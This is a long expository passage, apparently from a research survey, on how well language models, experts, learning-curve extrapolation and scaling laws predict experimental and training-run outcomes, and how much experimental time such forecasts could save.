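By the √R² rule, a correlation of 0.85 would give a researcher 85% of the gain from the best option, compared with 70% for the best model in Bansal and colleagues' machine learning test. But the correlation covers effects from 70 experiments, and part of it may come from knowing which experiments have large effects. A researcher choosing between two versions of a message needs to know which will do better within one experiment. On a second set of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of experts' pooled predictions.

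Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that the predicted effects were also around twice the real size. In machine learning, by contrast, models underestimated the large effects. Such errors can mislead someone who skips the experiment. Suppose a campaign is worth its cost only if it changes at least 3% of people's minds, and the model predicts 4%. The researcher should expect about 2% and drop the campaign. Halving the predictions corrects the error on average, but researchers know to do this only because earlier experiments measured the real effects.

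GPT-4 also matched experts at predicting the results of a study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the average of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous generation of the model. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covered experiments on real-world behavior rather than surveys. It reported about 78% accuracy on 276 experiments, according to *The AI interviewer*, a later paper that reviews such work.

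### Protein structures

In structural biology, computed predictions have replaced part of the experimental work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In 2020, DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet released. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. Unlike in BrainBench, entrants had no list of possible answers to choose from.

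X-ray crystallography is the usual laboratory method for finding a protein's structure. Researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays through it and record the pattern they make. The detector measures the brightness of each spot but loses the phase, which describes how the waves line up and is needed to calculate the structure. Before predictions could replace this part of the work, researchers recovered the phases with further experiments, such as adding heavy atoms to the crystal, or by starting from the known structure of a similar protein.

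An AlphaFold prediction can now serve as the starting point for working out a protein's structure from X-ray data. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) tested this on data for 215 recently released structures. In 87% of cases, the procedure placed at least half of the protein's backbone atoms within 0.2 nanometers of their published positions. This can remove the need for extra experiments to obtain a starting point, but researchers still have to grow the crystal and measure the X-rays, and they can use those measurements to detect a wrong prediction.

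Biologists also use many predicted structures without measuring them, because DeepMind has released over 200 million. They skip the experiment at the risk that the prediction is wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray data and found that many matched closely, but some that AlphaFold had marked as highly reliable had parts in the wrong place. The predictions also left out other molecules that attach to a protein and can change its shape, and these are often what matters most to someone designing a drug.

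A stable problem and a large public archive made this success possible. The physics of folding doesn't change, so each new protein poses the same kind of problem as the last. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 measured structures that laboratories had been depositing in the Protein Data Bank since 1971, and from the sequences of many more proteins. The sequences help because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve.

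### Archives, noise and distance from past work

Larger archives help in social science too. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and the models' predictions for unseen studies improved. Machine learning researchers could build larger archives than researchers in most sciences, because computers record every run automatically, including the failures that papers leave out. Ko and colleagues already had about 500,000 logged programs. But those programs were small, and the largest training runs cost too much for anyone to collect thousands of them.

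Measurement noise limits even a perfect forecaster. If a share s of the variation in measured results reflects real differences and the rest is random error, the predictions of someone who knew every true effect would have a correlation of √s with the measurements, or about 0.71 when s = 0.5. Two of the replication projects had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so someone who knew that an effect was real and that large would still be wrong one time in ten when predicting that it would replicate. Measurements of protein structures are much less noisy, since laboratories that remeasure a protein with a stable shape usually get nearly the same structure.

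Predictions also get worse as experiments differ more from familiar ones, and even a small difference can matter. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that when researchers reworded moral scenarios, the models' answers no longer consistently matched people's. Interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, are also harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* describes a study that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are common in machine learning, where researchers test each new change on top of earlier successful ones.

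## Whether forecasters know which of their predictions to trust

A forecaster who is right 60% of the time can still let researchers skip some experiments if the forecaster knows which predictions are nearly certain. The researchers act on those predictions and run the other experiments, a practice called selective prediction. Ko and colleagues' agent did this by running any program whose output it could not predict confidently. So far, the confidence that general-purpose language models report when asked has been a poor guide to which of their predictions are right. Models trained on the outcomes of past experiments have done better.

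Suppose two forecasters make the same ten yes-or-no predictions, of which six turn out right. They differ only in how confident they are.

| Experiment | Prediction | Forecaster A's confidence | Forecaster B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | Wrong | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | Right | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | Right | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | Wrong | 50% | 60% |
| 6 | Right | 95% | 60% |
| 7 | Wrong | 50% | 60% |
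| 8 | Right | 50% | 60% |
| 9 | Wrong | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | Right | 50% | 60% |

Both forecasters are well calibrated. Half of A's 50% predictions are right, and so are six of B's ten 60% predictions. But a researcher who requires 95% confidence can skip experiments 1 and 6 using A's predictions and none using B's. Selective prediction therefore also needs discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to the predictions that turn out right. The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is 0.20 for A and 0.24 for B.

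Average accuracy still limits how much anyone can skip. On yes-or-no questions, a calibrated forecaster's confidence never falls below 50%. If a share s of the predictions are right 95% of the time and the rest are coin tosses, the overall accuracy is a = 0.95s + 0.5(1 − s), so

s = (a − 0.5)/0.45.

At 60% accuracy, s is at most 22%, and at 80% accuracy it is at most 67%. If all the experiments take equally long, the speed-ups, given by 1/(1 − f), are at most 1.3 and 3 times.

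### What experts and models know about their own predictions

*SciPredict*, from April 2026, tests whether models can tell which of their predictions to trust. Its 405 questions cover physics, biology and chemistry. Researchers at Scale AI and several universities drew them from papers published after March 31, 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data. One question describes tests of two species of capuchin monkey and asks which will be more tolerant of companions at feeding time and better at solving puzzles. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, and the others ask for a number or a written answer.

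Fifteen language models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. Three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and each answered questions in their own area. Models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in each answer and how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment. The table gives the experts' accuracy at each rating, with the number of questions in brackets.

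| Rating | Accuracy by feasibility | Accuracy by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 3% (65) | 12% (50) |
| 2 | 6% (135) | 13% (96) |
| 3 | 12% (49) | 17% (92) |
| 4 | 27% (107) | 29% (147) |
| 5 (highest) | 76% (49) | 30% (20) |

When the experts also received relevant background facts, their accuracy rose to 80% at the highest feasibility rating, but was about 5% across the two lowest. They could therefore tell quite well which results they could foresee. Their confidence in their answers was much less useful, since even their most confident answers were wrong 70% of the time. This difference shows how much the wording of a rating can matter. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), a study of how AI systems should make scientific decisions, argues that confidence has to refer to something definite, such as whether a chosen action is correct.

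Some of this skill may come from knowing that someone has already measured nearly the same thing. One expert answered a question about collisions between gold nuclei by citing a value of about 0.4 from an earlier run of the same detector. The expert rated the question very feasible, and the answer was within the accepted range. The models had no web search, so they could not look up earlier measurements.

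Even the experts' judgment would save only a little time. The 49 questions with the highest feasibility rating make up just 12% of the total, and one in five answers to them was wrong, which is too many errors to justify skipping a long series of experiments.

The models' confidence ratings were much less informative. Gemini 3 Pro was right 25% of the time at confidence level 4 and 26% at level 5. Qwen 3 235B gave the highest rating to about 312 of its 405 answers, and 17% of those were right. GPT-5.2's ratings were more informative, since it was right 8% of the time at level 2 and 24% at level 4. Part of that difference in accuracy between levels may only reflect the type of question, because GPT-5.2 was less confident about numerical questions, which every model found hard.

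The experts' feasibility ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. A researcher could therefore have an expert judge which experiments are predictable and have a model make the predictions, though the expert's time would limit how many experiments the researcher could skip.

### Whether post-training makes models overconfident

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and answer helpfully. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions about facts. The study measured calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy. The average gap was about 6 percentage points before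 post-training. Afterward it was 19 points, and 22 when the question was in the usual chat format, although the models answered slightly more questions correctly.

One explanation Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite is that post-training often uses a second model to score answers, and such models tend to score confident answers higher whether or not they are right. They also found that models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. A research agent judging its own forecasts would have the same bias, but presenting the forecasts as someone else's reduces it without retraining.

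It is less clear whether newer models have improved. In each of the three model families in that study, the larger model was better calibrated, but the study did not include the leading commercial models. *SciPredict* reports some signs of improvement. GPT-5.2 reported low confidence in about 84 answers, compared with 19 for OpenAI's older o3. Claude Opus 4.5 did so for about 145, compared with 16 for Opus 4.1. These low-confidence answers were also less accurate than the rest. But Gemini 3 Pro almost never reported low confidence, and stronger models have since replaced all of these.

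### Why some scoring rules reward honesty

A model that earns a reward only for correct answers has no reason to state its uncertainty accurately. A proper scoring rule fixes this by making the honest probability the one with the best expected score. The Brier score is an example. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

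The choice of p doesn't affect the second term, and the first term is zero only when p equals q. If q is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for claiming certainty. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and the outcome instead of its square, the same forecaster would do best by claiming certainty, with an expected penalty of 0.30 compared with 0.42 for honestly stating 0.7.

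A proper scoring rule rewards knowledge as well as honesty. The second term is smallest when q is near 0 or 1, so a forecaster can improve the score by learning enough to be justifiably sure.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training a model with rewards for justified confidence and penalties for confident errors. Before this training, the model was more than 70% confident in most of its wrong answers. The training reduced these confident errors without making the model's reasoning less accurate.

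### Training on the results of biology experiments

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, applied this method to forecasts of real experiments. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, dates from October 2026 and has three parts:

- whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell;
- whether a type of cancer cell depends on a gene to grow; and
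- whether a genetic variant is associated with a human trait.

Each case gives the model a hypothesis and the results of 2 to 16 other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant. The model then outputs the probability that a hidden result supports the hypothesis. The hypothesis is true in half the cases.

Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 from an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 96,000 such cases. The reward was 1 minus the squared error of the model's stated probability. They also trained a version that outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text, using a different proper scoring rule. In the table, the calibration gap is the average difference between the stated probability and how often hypotheses given that probability were true. The last column is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false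 one.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration gap | True ranked above false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 points | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 26 points | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 24 points | 75% |
| Qwen3 before training | 0.334 | 31 points | 66% |
| Ibis0, written probability | 0.193 | 3 points | 77% |
| Ibis0, direct output | 0.177 | 7 points | 82% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could distinguish true hypotheses from false ones, but their probabilities were so far off that they scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident because their probabilities were too low on average, not because the models were too cautious. A model that gives a hypothesis a 10% chance when 35% of such hypotheses are true is too confident that the hypothesis is false.

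The models' low probabilities may have been partly reasonable. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect and about 10% of the gene and cell pairs show a dependency, but Igoe and colleagues selected cases so that half the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5's gap was much smaller, at 8 points, on genetic associations, where the source catalog consists mostly of positive findings. However, telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

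Training on outcomes therefore taught the model the right scale for its probabilities and improved the ranking. A simple correction fitted to known results could nearly match the improvement in scale, but no such correction can improve the ranking. The training and test sets overlapped, and over half of the hidden results in the genetic association test had appeared somewhere in the training evidence. Removing the overlapping cases changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorization does not explain the improvement.

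Igoe and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose experiments. A program calculated which of 16 possible experiments would reduce Ibis0's uncertainty most, and its first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model's first choice. This comparison favors Ibis0, because information was measured using Ibis0's own probabilities. The program's choices increased belief in the true answer only slightly faster than Claude Opus 5's choices did. Ibis0 was no better than other models when asked directly which experiment to run, so its calibration helped only when a program calculated with its probabilities.

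### Acting only on the confident predictions

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) measures how accurate trained models are on the questions they are most confident about. For most combinations of model and field, accuracy was at least 80% on a subset of these questions, which made up as much as about a third of the total. This was true even in some fields where accuracy on all the questions was only 50% to 60%. In all 24 combinations, models were more confident when they were right. The models learned to judge research from the records that institutions leave, so the study supports selective prediction in general but doesn't show that a model can tell which experimental results it will predict correctly.

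Training a forecaster on outcomes doesn't always make its confidence trustworthy. Mule and colleagues trained models to pick the better of two machine learning ideas, and the models still assigned overconfident probabilities to their answers. For models that reason before answering, one cause is that the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning already written. If the reasoning favors the first idea, the model will almost certainly name it, even if the reasoning is wrong. The study is the most direct evidence here about machine learning research, and it suggests that researchers should check a forecaster's confidence against known results before relying on it.

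Conformal prediction is a formal way to decide which predictions to trust. The researcher takes past experiments with known results and finds a cutoff that would have kept the true result on the forecaster's list of plausible results in, say, 90% of cases. For a new experiment, the forecaster lists every result that passes the cutoff, and the researcher might skip the experiment if only one remains. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all experiments, so the forecaster could be wrong more often on the ones the researcher skips.

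The guarantee also requires new experiments to be like the old ones, so that shuffling their order would make no difference. Igoe and colleagues broke this condition by training the direct-output model on two of their three areas of biology and testing it on the third. It kept only 26% to 70% of the fully trained model's performance on the Brier score. Its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, perhaps because in every area half the hypotheses were true, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. In an unfamiliar field, such a model resembles forecaster B, whose confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help a researcher decide which experiments to skip.

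## Predicting a training run from its first part or from smaller runs

Forecasters do better when they can see some early results, as Foster and colleagues found with short pilot experiments. Researchers can get such results from the first part of a run and predict the rest, or from smaller models and predict how a larger one will turn out.

Both methods take time, which limits how much waiting they can save. Suppose a researcher can always tell after the first 20% of a run how it will end, and starts the next experiment at that point. Then f is 0.8, and research goes at most 5 times as fast. If the first 10% were enough, research could go at most 10 times as fast.

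### Fitting a curve to the first part of a run

Loss usually falls quickly at the start of training and then levels off. To extrapolate a learning curve, the forecaster chooses a formula with this shape, such as

L(t) = a + b·t^(−c).

Here L(t) is the loss at time t, a is the level the loss approaches, b is how far the loss is above that level at t = 1, and c determines how fast the gap closes. The forecaster finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the measurements so far, then uses them to predict the loss at the end of the run.

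Suppose the loss is 4.0 after 1,000 steps, 3.0 after 4,000 and 2.5 after 16,000. If t is the number of steps in thousands, the curve a + b/t^c fits all three points exactly when a = 2, b = 2 and c = 0.5, and it predicts a loss of 2 + 2/√100 = 2.2 after 100,000 steps. But measurements are noisy. If the third loss had been measured as 2.52, the same calculation would give about 2.24, so an error of 0.02 in one measurement changes the forecast by more than twice as much. A careful forecaster therefore considers every curve that passes reasonably close to the points and gives more weight to those that fit better. The weighted predictions of these curves form a probability distribution for the final loss.

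The researcher compares this distribution with the best finished run. Suppose the distribution is a bell curve centered on 2.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the best finished run reached 2.10. The new run has about a 2% chance of beating that, so a rule that stops runs with less than a 5% chance would stop this one. If the best run had reached only 2.15, the chance would be 16%, and the new run would continue.

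In *Speeding Up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) searched for good settings for small image-recognition networks and stopped unpromising runs early. They combined 11 formulas to predict how each run would continue, because no single formula described every learning curve. Every 30 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), their program estimated the chance that the current run would beat the best one so far, and stopped the run if the chance was below 5%. This made the search about twice as fast. When the program stopped a run, it gave the search method the run's predicted score, so later choices of settings depended partly on predictions.

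If good runs are rare, a rule that stops any run with less than a 5% chance of beating the best so far can stop most of them. Suppose 4 runs in 100 would beat the best so far, and the rule stops 80 runs that each had a 3% chance of doing so. On average, the stopped runs include 2.4 of the 4 good ones, even though every probability was correct.

Pausing a run is safer than stopping it for good. *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Swersky, Snoek and Adams, 2014) describes a program that keeps a group of partly trained models and forecasts the final loss of each. It then resumes an old run or starts a new one, whichever would reveal most about the best settings. The forecasts assume that loss decays exponentially toward its final value. The method saved time on three simpler kinds of model, but Domhan and colleagues reported that it did not yet work well for deep neural networks, possibly because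 assuming a single curve shape was too restrictive.

Calculating the distribution used to be slow. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes LC-PFN, a neural network trained on 10 million artificial learning curves. It makes a forecast in under a tenth of a second, which is fast enough to check a run after every epoch. The most accurate version of the older method took over 100 seconds. On 45 of 53 real tasks, stopping runs based on LC-PFN's forecasts found good models 2 to 6 times as fast as training every run in full.

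LC-PFN failed on three image tasks whose learning curves bend partway through, a shape missing from the artificial curves it was trained on. *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) describes a later model of the same type that handles at most 10 settings, and lists scaling the approach to language model pretraining as a remaining challenge.

### Stopping the weakest runs without a forecast

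Successive halving is a simpler method that uses no curve formula. The researcher trains many settings briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one remains. With 16 settings and a full run of 16 epochs, the procedure looks like this:

| Round | Settings still running | Train up to epoch | Extra epochs per setting | Total extra epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
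| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The total is 48 epochs if the surviving runs continue from where they paused, or 80 if each round starts again from the beginning. Training all 16 settings in full would take 256 epochs.

The winner still trains for all 16 epochs, so successive halving cannot produce a finished model sooner than that, however many chips are available. A team with 16 chips could train every setting in full in the same time, so the method only frees up chips, starting with eight after the first epoch. A researcher with one chip does save time, because the whole search takes 48 epochs instead of 256.

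Successive halving works only if the settings that lead early also tend to lead at the end. A model that learns in small steps may start slowly but end up best, and the procedure would drop it in the first round. To make this less likely, *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) runs the procedure several times, with a different wait before the first cut each time. In the paper's example, a full run takes 81 epochs, and each round keeps the best third. The first version starts 81 settings and makes its first cut after one epoch. The next three start 27, 9 and 6 settings and make their first cuts after 3, 9 and 27 epochs. The last version trains 5 settings in full and drops none.

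Running all five versions takes about five times as much computation as running one, but the researcher doesn't have to know in advance how long to train settings before dropping the weak ones. When Li and colleagues tuned a network that reads handwritten digits, the version that started with 27 settings did best, and Hyperband did nearly as well. On three other image datasets, Hyperband was over 20 times as fast as training with random settings in full.

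Slow starters were apparently not a serious problem on those datasets, because repeating only the version that drops settings earliest did even better on two of them. Hyperband also protects slow starters only partly. In the example, only 5 of the 128 settings are sure to get a full run, so a rare slow starter will probably still be dropped.

### Reading the settings as well as the curve

Successive halving and curve fitting don't use what the researcher knows about a run. For example, many training plans reduce the step size near the end, which usually lowers the loss, but the early part of the curve doesn't show this drop. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use such knowledge. Its benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 real training runs: 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts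 tasks and learns from rewards), and 232 that individual users posted on Hugging Face's website.

The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, its settings, a description and parts of the training code. It then predicts the curve at eight later points, the last of which is the end of the run. Zhao and colleagues compared each forecast with the simplest one, which repeats the last observed value:

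skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value).

A forecast has a skill of 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it is no better than repeating the last value, and below 0 if it is worse. Results from different runs were combined by taking the geometric mean of their error ratios.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
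| Pretraining and fine-tuning together | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs posted by users | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The first three rows cover loss curves, which are mostly smooth. On these curves, the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was only slightly more accurate than LC-PFN, which uses no information about the experiment beyond the curve itself. Both reduced the error of the simple forecast by nearly two-thirds. Descriptions and code did not consistently help the strongest models here, so the shape of the curve already contained most of the useful information.

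Reward curves are noisier, and knowing about the experiment helped more. Access to the description and code raised Claude Opus 5's skill from 0.33 to 0.43. Skill at predicting reward curves varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the best models on fine-tuning, but its skill on reinforcement learning was −0.15, which is worse than repeating the last value.

Forecasts of the users' runs were poor largely because their logs had only about 7 measurements in each 2% of a run, compared with 59 in the professional projects. A company that logs its own runs in detail should therefore expect results closer to those in the upper rows of the table. It could also forecast earlier in a run. On a subset of the loss curves, the strongest language models had a skill of 0.51 to 0.54 after 10% of the run, compared with 0.61 to 0.62 after 20%. LC-PFN's skill dropped more, from 0.48 after 20% to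 0.18 after 10%.

Access to similar past runs improved the forecasts more than letting models work as agents did. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar runs in a database of 1,726, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. A database of 17 runs gave no clear benefit because it rarely contained a close match. Letting models work as agents, with a programming environment and literature search, cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and raised skill by at most 0.11.

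Training on past runs also worked for predicting loss curves, where a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 918 logged runs, matched Claude Opus 5. On reinforcement learning, none of the models trained this way predicted better than a baseline that repeats the last observed value, and training on more public runs made their predictions worse.

### Spotting runs that will fail

Some runs break down partway, for example because the loss suddenly rises and never recovers. Stopping them early would save computing, but Zhao and colleagues found that their monitors gave little useful warning. They compared 100 runs that failed with 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was only 2% of the planned training away, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was 10% away, the figure was 61% to 67%.

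In practice, a monitor also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Even when monitors were allowed to stop one healthy run in five by mistake, the best ordinary monitor, a simple statistical model of the training curve, caught only 41% of the failures. The language models caught 36%. One other monitor did better, but only because it used the same quantity that the researchers had used to label 38 of the failures. The training curve may contain too little warning of failure. Researchers who investigate a troubled run also look at its data, outputs and update sizes, which the monitors did not have.

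### Choosing which runs to finish

Forecasts of unfinished runs can also help a researcher choose which ones to finish. Zhao and colleagues tested this in two small studies.

The first test used 72 training runs of a small language model, covering every combination of three step sizes, two schedules for reducing the step size, six random seeds, and the code with or without one change. The change stopped part of the model from learning after step 150. This was after the first 20% of the run, so the early curves did not show its effect. In the 36 pairs of runs that differed only in this change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the better run every time. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark gave the right answer 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098, close to the measured increase of 0.116.

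The perfect score on 36 pairs required only knowing that a model usually gets worse when part of it stops learning, because all the pairs test that same change. The effect was also about 19 times the typical variation between identical runs, so chance rarely reversed the order. Claude Opus 5 was right on 73% of the 33 schedule pairs, which were a harder test. Still, the perfect score shows that a description can supply information that no curve fitter could find in the early part of a run.

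The second study replayed 85 pretraining runs, in ten sets, from two public projects, Marin and DCLM. GPT-5.6 Sol was given the first 20% of every run in a set and chose one to finish. On average, the chosen run's final loss was higher than the best in its set by less than 1% of the gap between the best and worst runs. A researcher who simply finished the runs that were ahead at the 20% mark would have to finish the top quarter at Marin and the top half at DCLM to do as well. Compared with that method, the forecasts saved 33.5% of the training budget at Marin and 42.6% at DCLM.

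Stopping runs early saves the compute needed to finish them. With eight runs, training all of them for the first 20% uses as much compute as 1.6 full runs, and finishing one adds 0.8, for a total of 2.4. Finishing two brings the total to 3.2, and finishing four brings it to 4.8. Even a perfect forecaster can't save the compute used for the first 20% of every run. As with successive halving, the chosen run still takes just as long to train.

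The savings did not extend to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, where using the forecasts was no better than finishing the runs that were ahead at the time. Ten sets of runs is also a small sample, and all came from projects with good records.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to research agents, by plotting the best score an agent had reached so far against the time it had spent. No forecaster given only the early part of a single attempt predicted the rest better than a baseline that assumed no further progress. These curves stay flat for long periods and then jump when the agent finds something new. Models that saw the early parts of all the attempts at each task could rank the tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The ranking could help a company decide which tasks to assign more agents to, but it would not predict what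 those agents would find.

### Extending reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning curves become easier to predict when each measurement averages many answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested their models every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed:

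R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The formula separates how fast a method learns from how well it ends up performing, which a researcher might otherwise confuse. According to an updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the formula can reliably predict large runs from early ones that use little compute.

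*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives reason for more caution, because it found that the ceiling usually becomes visible only late in training, after more computing than most teams can afford. Before that point, if the pass rate is plotted against the logarithm of computing, a straight line fits as well as the S-curve. Both formulas had an average R² above 0.99 on the data used to fit them. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to twice the amount of computing covered by that data, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

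A curve that fits the first part of a run well may still predict the rest badly. Suppose a run's pass rate starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 70% and has now reached 50%, with B = 1. At twice the current compute, the S-curve and a line with the same current slope, straight against the logarithm of compute, both predict about 57%. At 16 times the current compute, the S-curve predicts 68% and the line predicts 78%, which is above the ceiling. A researcher who trusts forecasts only up to twice the current compute has to complete at least half of the run first, so f is at most 0.5.

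### Scaling laws

Smaller runs can provide a forecast before the large run even starts. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's final loss depends on its size and its training data. The most common form is

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Researchers find E, a, b, α and β by fitting the formula to many small runs.

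Training compute, C, is proportional to N × D. If researchers choose the best balance of N and D for each amount of compute, the gap between the loss and E shrinks in proportion to C^(−γ). With γ = 0.15, for example, 100 times as much compute halves the gap. If E is 2 and a small model has a loss of 3.0, a model trained with 100 times the compute should reach 2.5, and one trained with 10,000 times the compute should reach 2.25.

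The best-known success is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. The company accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4. A developer can use such a forecast to check whether a large run is going as planned, but still has to carry out the run to get the model.

Scaling laws have also misled developers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than training data as computing power increases, so developers trained large language models on too little text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how later research traced the disagreement to details such as how researchers counted parameters and how carefully they adjusted settings for each model size. These details matter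 most in small models, so errors in small runs affected decisions about the largest models.

Lourie and colleagues argue that small runs have often seemed unreliable because they were poorly tuned. They used models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible, and 16 were still too few. With 64, a law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 it predicted accurately. Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

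This much tuning is practical because small runs take so little computing. If training data grow in proportion to model size, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much computing as training about 65,000 models with 4 million. The smallest runs finish in under an hour on one chip, and hundreds can run at once because none depends on another. Small runs can therefore shorten the wait as well as save computing, whereas successive halving cannot shorten the wait for a team with plenty of chips.

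Predictions become less accurate the further they extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law several times, each time with 128 different runs at each of four small model sizes. The fits agreed closely near the data but diverged for larger models, because predictions for very large models depend mostly on E. Small models have losses far above E, so it is hard to estimate E from them.

Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two designs for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The designs differ in where they place normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The field took nearly three years to settle on placing it before each main operation. That design also did better in the small runs, within the range of sizes tested. But when each design had its own value of E, the fitted curves crossed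 and the other design did better at larger sizes, which did not happen when both shared one value. Lourie and colleagues chose the accepted design partly because it was also easier to tune. That is sensible, but they already knew which design the field had chosen.

### From loss to test scores

Users care about what a model can do, but scores on particular tasks are harder to extrapolate than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate. The pattern could also depend on details of the test. Two studies used the same set of common-sense questions with different numbers of answer choices, and scores rose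 and fell in one but followed a clean trend in the other.

The earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), reached a more positive conclusion because it predicted the average score over many tasks, and the irregularities of single tasks partly cancel in an average. Predicting the average is enough to forecast a model's overall capability, but not to tell whether a change will improve a particular skill such as programming.

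Accuracy is part of the problem, because it measures only whether the model's top answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10%, then 20%, then 30% as it grows, while the most likely wrong answer stays at 35%. Its score on that question remains zero, although the model is getting better. If the right answer then reaches 36%, the score jumps to one. Consistent with this, *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) found that loss on a single task is a more stable measure than accuracy.

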